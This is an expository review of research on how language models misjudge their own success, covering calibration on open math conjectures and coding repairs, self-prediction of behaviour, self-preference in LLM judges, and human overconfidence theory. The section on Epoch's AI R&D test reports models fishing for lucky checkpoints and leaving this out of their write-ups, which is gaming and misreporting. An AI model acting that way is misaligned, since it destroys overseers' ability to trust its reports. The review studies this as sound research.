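The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested date from 2025. Hu and colleagues found no calibration figures in developers' reports on major models up to GPT-5.5, so evidence about later models has to come mostly from outside researchers, who have produced little of it so far.

The most direct test is on open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using calculus. Each had to be one that the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and the model had to state that chance. It then spent three weeks working on all of them, with access to the web and parallel copies of itself. Proofs in Lean, a language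 for computer-checked mathematics, backed up its solutions.

Khaitan and colleagues dropped 13 entries because someone had already solved the problem or its statement was faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, but its own estimates implied it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average estimate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
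| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The overconfidence gap was 51 points, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. Predicting 10% every time would have scored 0.09, though that would have required knowing the approximate success rate in advance. The model was much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances of solving them, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so its ratings would have helped a mathematician with limited time choose which problems to start with.

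The model often found a way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler claim and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. It reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it never proved. It also misjudged some problems because it lacked knowledge of the recent literature.

The model had nine successes against nearly 54 expected, but part of this shortfall may come from how it chose the list. Even if its estimates for all open conjectures were right on average, with random errors in both directions, a list of those with high estimates would contain many it had overrated by chance. The model would then look overconfident on the list even if it wasn't overconfident in general. Nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains without estimates for the conjectures it left out. BigCodeBench doesn't have this problem because the models made predictions for every task. Some of the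 solved conjectures were also closely related and were solved by the same argument, so the nine successes are not all independent evidence. The effort per problem wasn't fixed either, so a longer campaign might have solved more.

This model family shows a similar pattern on ordinary question answering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its answers a confidence above 90%, with an average of about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was close to calibrated on the simpler version of the same test. When it gave a confidence of 90% or more, the average was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. These figures describe confidence in answers already given, which are easier to judge than a task not yet begun.

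The improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models may have continued. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.069 for Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.5 was an exception at 0.141. A human tester had a lower error than any of the models.

GPT-5.6 is still overconfident, both when it predicts its success and when it rates its finished answers, but new models vary in how overconfident they are. Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident, even on the version of the question-answering test with buried evidence. Where it gave a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% of those answers were right. It might still be overconfident about tasks it hasn't begun.

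### What the predictions draw on

The trivia experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggested that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may be an estimate of how hard a question is for models in general. The same may be true of its predictions about longer tasks.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems or repairs software by typing commands. GLM-5.2 is a large, highly capable model, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a personal device. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Neither prediction seems to have depended much on the ability of the model that made it.

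The averages show a similar pattern. Suvarna and colleagues report the success rates and the overconfidence gaps, and adding them together gives the approximate average predictions:

| Model | Easier set: predicted | Easier set: actual | Harder set: predicted | Harder set: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

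On the easier set, the models' actual success rates varied by 31 points, while their predictions varied by only 9. GLM-5.2 made the highest predictions of the three models but was the least overconfident because it succeeded more often. Higher success rates might also explain part of the Claude trend on BigCodeBench, since a model family that gets better at the tasks will look less overconfident even if its predictions never change.

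The predictions weren't entirely generic, though. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

A model can predict its working time fairly accurately by making a generic guess, without knowing its own speed. In a preliminary study described in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two coding agents how long they would take to rebuild various programs from scratch. Both tended to answer about an hour and a half, almost regardless of the program. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because it was just slow enough for the standard guess to be roughly right.

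### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested directly whether a model's statements about itself contain anything specific to that model. They looked mostly at behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to user pressure, lies when its instructions push it to, or breaks a company's rules while acting as its agent. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with a little reasoning.

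Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour under a range of conditions. To study giving in to pressure, for example, Blandfort and Pawar used multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When a model answered correctly, the user insisted on a different answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched its answer in each subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour. Some models scored zero because they predicted 0% for every condition.

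Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Models could predict almost nothing about their own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact items improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance). Models shown their own measured behaviour under other conditions scored +0.19, while a different model that read the same record scored +0.28. More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

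A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' predictions about themselves (+0.35) than with its own predictions. Averaging gives the other models a slight advantage, because it cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the predictions had come from introspection, the first correlation should have been much higher than the second.

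After allowing for how the other models behaved, the predictions from exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with a model's own behaviour. This may come from a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items carefully and noticing something that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

Asking about "you" clearly made the answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On a knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs to be confirmed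 on new data.

The same shift could be one source of overestimation. If so, asking a coding agent how likely "a capable AI agent" is to fix a bug should produce lower and more accurate estimates than asking how likely "you" are to fix it. Anyone who already has predictions of the second kind could test this with little extra work.

### Why this says little about capability

It is tempting to conclude that models know nothing specific about what they can do. The results don't support that, because the only evaluation of capability had almost nothing specific to find. It measured each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, subject by subject. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to a model with the formula

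$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that random measurement error would allow. The share reached about 97% for some of the evaluations in which the model acted as a company's agent. For capability it was about 4%, which means $r$ was 98% of $c$. The same subjects were hard for nearly all the models. Predictions based only on which subjects are hard for AI in general could therefore have been almost perfect, which left little room to detect self-knowledge.

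Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions. If a model raised every estimate by 20 points, its correlation would stay the same while its overconfidence gap grew by 20 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's estimate of its overall ability is accurate, which is what matters when a coding agent calls itself an expert.

Testing whether a model knows its own abilities requires tasks that some models can do and others can't. Kadavath and colleagues had such tasks for two models trained on different data, and found a difference of only five to seven points in favour of the questions that only the model being tested could answer. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered don't provide this test for most of their models, because those models were given only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could have earned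 the full 50 cents per contract by knowing which tasks are hard for language models, without knowing anything about itself.

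## How language models judge work they have finished

In the repair experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, being able to inspect a finished patch did little to help coding agents judge their work. Finished work should be easier to judge than work not yet begun, because an agent that reads its own patch no longer has to guess how hard the bug is or which approach it will take.

### Before, during and after a repair

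Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose fixes change 107 lines in about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted the repairs. The estimators, which were fresh runs of the same models, never ran the code, so the results apply to review by reading, without any testing. Their average estimates were:

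| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In ordinary reviews of finished patches, the models overestimated their success by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

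All three models were far too optimistic before any patch existed, so the finished patch was not the original source of their overconfidence. Seeing the patch raised average confidence only for GPT-5.2-Codex, by three points. Gemini 3 Pro became less overconfident, but its average had started at 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as riskier than another.

### Why a plausible patch can mislead

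One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success. It named the biggest risk as not knowing, without an outside reference, exactly what the underlying browser engine called the setting. After the work, the estimator saw a tidy patch, judged that the "logic seems sound" and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Reading a patch can show whether its logic is consistent, but not whether a name in it matches one in software the reviewer can't access, so the risk the first estimator identified remained. The reviewer is also the same model as the author, so a mistaken assumption that led the author to write a wrong line may also make that line look right to the reviewer.

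How far a sound-looking patch should raise an estimate depends on how often failed patches look sound too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{looks sound} \mid \text{works})}{\Pr(\text{looks sound} \mid \text{fails})}$$

Suppose 95% of working patches look sound, and so do 90% of failed ones. A reviewer who sees that a patch looks sound should then raise a 45% estimate that it works to only 46%. To justify a rise to 82%, working patches would have to look sound about 5.6 times as often as failed ones. The difference was nowhere near that large for these reviewers, who gave working and failed patches almost the same spread of estimates.

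Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewing model, which then no longer takes the difficulty of the task into account. If so, estimates made before the work should separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it. They did, slightly, for all three models: AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even if the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimates one time in eight, and these three weren't independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. The results are therefore only weak evidence that seeing the patch made the estimates worse, and they give no clear sign that it helped.

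### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to list a patch's strengths and rarely tries to break it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to explore the code, look for flaws and report them before estimating the patch's chance of success.

Another patch that failed was meant to make a missing book identifier appear in search results on Open Library, a book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

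In a case like this, the reviewer has learned something. But telling a model to look for bugs could also just lower its estimates for every patch, which would make it look better calibrated because success rates are so low. If that is the only effect, the estimates will fall as much for working patches as for failed ones.

As described earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally on working and failed patches, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell more on failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates also fell more on failed patches (18 points) than on working ones (5 points), and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. There were only 22 successes, so that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The bug-hunting reviewers also took more steps (23 on average, compared with 13) and cost more than twice as much. Some of the gain for Claude and Gemini may have come from the longer review rather than the instruction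 to look for bugs.

All three models were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points after hunting for bugs. Asking several models for a verdict gave little protection against overconfidence. Before the work, all three gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. When they hunted for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44 tasks and were correct on 38% of those. The two conditions differ in timing as well as prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the bug hunt contributed.

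### Confidence that falls and confidence that rises

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 64% before the work to 17% at the three-quarter point, ten points below its true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". Between the quarter and three-quarter points, confidence dropped in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Claude's average estimate then jumped to 61% for the finished patch.

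Claude's doubt was almost useless as a warning because it was about as strong on runs that would succeed as on runs that would fail. Its estimates fell by 46 points on the successes and 38 on the failures. Stopping every run in which Claude had lost confidence would have discarded slightly more good work than bad.

The jump at the end probably occurred because the final reviewer saw only the task, the patch and the repaired code, which don't show how much trouble the agent had writing the patch. The estimator at the three-quarter point saw everything the agent had done so far, including wrong turns and half-written code.

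Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend, with every Claude Sonnet model growing more overconfident as it worked. Several differences between the two experiments could account for this. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the repair gave an estimate after each tool call. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a new agent read the record of another agent's unfinished work and was asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, and being asked about confusion encourages doubt. The models also differed, and SWE-bench Pro is harder than the collection Barkan and colleagues used.

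The most interesting difference is whose work the model thinks it is judging. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that language models judge the same work more leniently when it appears to be their own. That would make the two experiments' results differ in the observed direction, but it wouldn't by itself explain why confidence rose steadily in one and fell steadily in the other. Running both designs with one model on the same tasks would show how much each difference matters.

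### People and chatbots after a test

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn something from doing a task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news report by Bittel, describes a 2025 experiment in which Cash and colleagues compared people with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (at first called Bard), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The tasks were answering trivia questions, predicting the outcomes of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches in a game like Pictionary. The researchers collected the data over two years, so they tested several versions of the chatbots.

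Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate how well they would do on a task, and afterwards how well they had done. Both tended to overestimate beforehand, and their actual results were fairly similar. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates to be closer to their actual scores. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots didn't lower their estimates and, if anything, became more overconfident.

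Gemini, the extreme case, predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Its overestimate grew from about 9 sketches to more than 13. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20, about as many as people did. Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other chatbots.

Having done the task may help people more because they remember struggling when they couldn't recognise the scribbles. A chatbot that has written "bicycle", "teapot" and so on under 20 scribbles has a list of answers to look back on, and the list looks the same whether the answers were easy or were guesses. This explanation is only a conjecture, but it fits the way Claude's doubts disappeared once the reviewer had just the patch to look at. Models may also be getting better at judging their finished work, since Claude Fable 5 was close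 to calibrated about its finished answers in the question-answering test described earlier.

### When a preference for one's own work is justified

Developers often use a language model to pick the better of two answers, and sometimes the model wrote one of them. If its own answers are correct more often than the alternatives, it should pick them more often. Self-preference is a bias only when the model rates its own output above output of equal or better quality from others, so a test for that bias needs an independent measure of quality.

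*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions with known answers. Five models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose an answer to a question about each and gave a short reason. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Mahbub and Feng showed every pair in both orders and dropped any verdict that changed with the order. When a judge chose its own answer, they call the choice harmless if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

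DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, picked itself as the winner in 73% of its contests, although it had the right answer in only 66%. It must therefore have picked itself in at least a fifth of the contests where it was wrong. Careless mistakes can't explain this result, because random errors would have moved its figure towards 50%. Weaker models underestimated their win rate, and often preferred another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

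A model that prefers its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. If it misunderstood the passage when it answered, it will probably misunderstand it again when it judges, and will prefer the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to remove this effect by comparing each judge with a baseline built from models of matched capability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on average, and five of the 11 judges fell to zero or below. Self-preference in the large model Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54% to 20%. On multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, however, seven of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant preference for themselves. Much of what earlier tests counted as self-preference was probably ordinary error, but some of it remained after the correction.

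### Familiar style and shared belief

Mahbub and Feng investigated whether judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with correctly identifying it as its own. To test whether recognition caused the preference, they replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but judges whose own answer was wrong then picked the right one more often. Mistral Small did so 34% of the time, up from 27%, and three other models added to the test improved by about three percentage points each.

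Mahbub and Feng then went further and had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall again. Without a difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

If a model prefers its own work because it agrees with what the work says, that preference is hard to call a bias in the usual sense, and it can't be removed without telling the model to ignore what it believes. But it is just as harmful, because a model that reviews its own work will tend to miss the mistakes that follow from its false beliefs.

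Long answers to medical questions can't be matched against an answer key, because one can be better than another in many ways. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gave the same answer. If a model ranks its answer highly because the answer is good, the panel should rank it highly too. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, including models whose answers rarely came first.

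Revealing which model had written each answer weakened judges' preference for their own answers by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much as their own. Both results are easier to explain by shared tastes and beliefs than by judges favouring a model because of its name. The panel consisted of language models, so a judge that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong, but it's hard to see why every judge would be more accurate than the panel only on its own answers.

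More capable models may not be fairer judges of their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's results, in which larger models judged more accurately overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was wrong.

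### Does self-preference explain the overconfidence?

Models might overestimate their repairs because they are biased toward their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own patches and each other's.

| Reviewer | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

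GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's preference for its own work was partly justified, since it succeeded on 35% of the full 100 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. The comparison covered 25 tasks and two models, too few to tell whether the rest of that preference was bias.

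More importantly, both reviewers overestimated every model's patches, and Gemini 3 Pro was even more optimistic about its rival's patches than about its own. Self-preference can't be the main reason for the overestimates, because a reviewer without it would still have been badly overconfident.

### Real tasks at a research group

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

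On some tasks that standard is partly a matter of house style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart, even though it had many of Epoch's charts to learn from. An Epoch designer's version was simple. Fable 5.1 may have a different taste in charts, or it may not have noticed that a reader would struggle with this one. Either way, Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes if a human had submitted it.

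Other flaws are errors rather than matters of taste. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe one round of tests in which six models each had a single attempt at 11 tasks without human help. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This is only one case, but it clearly shows a model misjudging its finished work because it attributed the effect of its own mistake to the models it was testing.

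### Reports the agents had reason to doubt

A language model that overstates its results doesn't always believe they are that good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique for language models that would improve on a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

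GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the human technique's gain after Epoch adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reported better results than their work justified. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

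The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The episode isn't clear evidence of misjudgement, because the models' working contained a more accurate assessment than their reports did. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had less reason to mislead anyone, since they only had to give a probability for a patch that the prompt didn't present as theirs. But someone who saw only the write-ups from Fable 5 and Sol could not have distinguished them from honest overestimates.

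## Believing oneself better than others

Overestimating one's results is different from believing oneself better than others. A coding agent might expect to fix 70% of a set of bugs and expect every rival to fix 90%. If they all fix 35%, the agent has greatly overestimated its own results but greatly underestimated its rank. Most of the evidence on language models so far concerns how they overestimate their own results. An agent that calls itself an expert may also be ranking itself too high.

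### Three kinds of overconfidence

In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that psychologists had been using one word for three things:

- **Overestimation** is expecting a better result than one gets. A student who thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly, when she got three, has overestimated her score.
- **Overplacement** is ranking oneself too high relative to others. A student who thinks she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
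- **Overprecision** is being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the students were too sure, even though what they were sure of was having done badly.

About 64% of the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and only 5% at overplacement. Most of the overestimation studies asked for a probability on each question, which mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who gives 90% to an answer with a 60% chance of being right is both too optimistic about the result and too certain. Most experiments on language models described above have the same ambiguity, and few ask the model to compare itself with anyone.

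### Why hard tasks make people modest

Moore and Healy wanted to explain why people overestimate their own performance most on hard tasks, yet rank themselves too low relative to others on those same tasks. Most people rate themselves below the median at juggling and above it at driving. Beginning drivers, who still find driving difficult, think they are worse than average.

Their explanation is that after a task, people know their own results imperfectly and other people's results even less well. Suppose a person $i$ takes a quiz and scores

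$$X_i = S + L_i$$

Here $S$ is the average score, which depends on how easy the quiz is, and $L_i$ is her skill or luck relative to everyone else. Before the quiz she expects $S$ to be about $m$, with variance $v_S$, and $L_i$ to be about zero, with variance $v_L$. In other words, she doesn't expect to beat anyone. Afterwards she has an impression $y$ of how she did, which equals her true score plus a random error with variance $v_E$. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate of her own score is

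$$E[X_i \mid y] = \frac{v_E\,m + (v_S + v_L)\,y}{v_S + v_L + v_E}$$

and her best estimate of another person's score is

$$E[X_j \mid y] = \frac{(v_L + v_E)\,m + v_S\,y}{v_S + v_L + v_E}$$

Both estimates lie between what she expected and her impression. The estimate for the other person stays closer to what she expected, because her impression is informative about that person only through the difficulty of the quiz. (For her own score, Moore and Healy print a weight of $v_L + v_E$ on $m$. This looks like a slip, since someone with a perfect impression would then still doubt her own score.)

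Take a quiz with ten questions, and let $m$ be 5, $v_S$ be 4, and $v_L$ and $v_E$ both be 2. Her estimate of her own score is then a quarter of the way from her impression back to 5, and her estimate of anyone else's is halfway back. Suppose everyone gets the same score and her impression is accurate:

| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual score | 1 | 9 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 2 | 8 |
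| Her estimate of another person's score | 3 | 7 |
| Error about herself | 1 too high | 1 too low |
| Error about her lead over others | 1 too low | 1 too high |

She makes all these errors without flattering herself, and in particular without self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on something else.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more money for accurate estimates. The overplacement figures account for real differences in score.

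| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

The results fit Moore and Healy's theory, and the errors showed no steady decline over the 18 quizzes. But the theory doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges of scores that contained the true score only 73% of the time.

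Language models overestimate their success most on hard tasks, such as the software repairs on which three models succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. If the models were like Moore and Healy's participants, they would have ranked themselves too low relative to others on those repairs. Large overestimates on hard tasks are therefore not evidence that a model believes it is better than others.

### Do models notice how hard a task is?

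Moore and Healy's participants adjusted their estimates a great deal, thinking they had scored 8.64 on the easy quizzes and 1.50 on the hard ones. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Like Moore and Healy, they grouped questions in tens and asked for an estimate of the number of right answers.

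The models adjusted much less than people. In one test, GPT-4o answered 100 factual questions from each of two sets. It got 74% right on the easier set and 36% on the harder one, but its average confidence was 78% on both. A model that reports 78% confidence on every question will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on very easy ones. Its errors about itself would resemble those of Moore and Healy's participants, but for the much simpler reason that its confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

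GPT-4o's confidence matched difficulty better, though, when Xu and colleagues asked it to estimate how many questions it could answer and didn't have it answer them in the same prompt. Its average confidence was then 75% on the easier set and 25% on the harder one. This method also made GPT-4o's estimates more sensitive to difficulty on school, college and expert science questions, but the estimates of Claude 3 and Llama 3 still changed little with difficulty.

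Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models answered about as accurately in every role, but they stated higher confidence as experts and lower as laymen. So an instruction such as "You are an expert programmer" might make a coding agent more confident without making it better at fixing bugs.

This experiment is harder to interpret as a test of overplacement. Xu and colleagues report that the models showed overplacement towards experts, but their score has the opposite sign to Moore and Healy's because it subtracts the model's overestimate of itself from its overestimate in the role. A positive score for the expert role therefore means that the "expert" was more overconfident than the model speaking as itself, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. The comparison also includes no other person. The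 "layman's" accuracy is that of GPT-4o playing a layman, and a real layman would do far worse on expert-level chemistry. The results show that stated confidence depends on the role, but not where a model ranks itself among others.

### When most people can rightly think they are above average

The economists Benoît and Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that 70% of a group can say they are in the top half without any of them fooling themselves, even though only half can be there. They had also made this argument in an earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007).

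Suppose half of a group of programmers are good and always pass a certain test. The other half are poor and pass it 40% of the time. Nobody knows at the start which half they belong to. The test is then passed by all of the good programmers and 40% of the poor ones, which makes 70% of the group. For someone who has passed, the chance of being good is

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

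So the 70% who passed can rightly say that they are probably in the better half. Two in seven of them are wrong, but none has made a mistake in reasoning. The 30% who failed know for certain that they are in the worse half.

Success is weaker evidence of superior ability when more poor programmers would also have succeeded. If poor programmers passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the chance of being good only from 50% to 53%. Passing three independent tests of the original kind would raise that chance from 50% to 94%. Success is therefore a legitimate reason to think better of oneself, but a learner that jumps to 95% after one pass of the original test has raised its estimate by 24 points too many.

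To make the right adjustment, the learner has to know how often others pass, which a language model's prompt usually doesn't say.

### What would show a real bias

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, argue that asking people whether they are above average isn't enough to show overconfidence, because the answer is ambiguous. They imagine a man who thinks his IQ is 80 with probability 45%, 110 with probability 45% and 115 with probability 10%. He could sensibly answer yes, because he gives himself a 55% chance of being above the median of 100, or no, because his average estimate is only 97.

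It is better to ask for probabilities. Suppose a share $x$ of a group each give a probability of at least $q$ to being in the top share $y$, where $q$ is greater than $y$. If their beliefs are sound, at least a share $q$ of these people really are in the top $y$, so

$$qx \le y$$

Programmers who pass the test satisfy this condition, since 0.71 times 0.7 is 0.5. In a well-known survey by Svenson, 82.5% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. If each of them meant that this was at least 50% likely, $qx$ is 0.41, well above 0.30. But Svenson didn't ask how likely they thought it was, so we can't tell whether the drivers violated the condition.

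If the experimenter also knows how people actually ranked, a stricter test requires that the share of the group who hold the belief and are in the top $y$ be at least $qx$. If everyone states a probability of being in the top half, the average must be 50%. In the programming example, 70% of the group say 71% and 30% say zero, which averages 50%.

Benoît and colleagues applied such tests to people taking easy quizzes. In one experiment, 129 participants chose between two ways to win $10: scoring in the top 30%, or drawing a blue chip from a bag in which half the chips were blue. Anyone who chose to bet on their score presumably thought they had at least a 50% chance of placing in the top 30%, so no more than 60% of a rational group should have made that choice. The researchers found some real overplacement in both of their experiments, though not on every test. Others who ran proper tests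 have found it in some cases and not in others.

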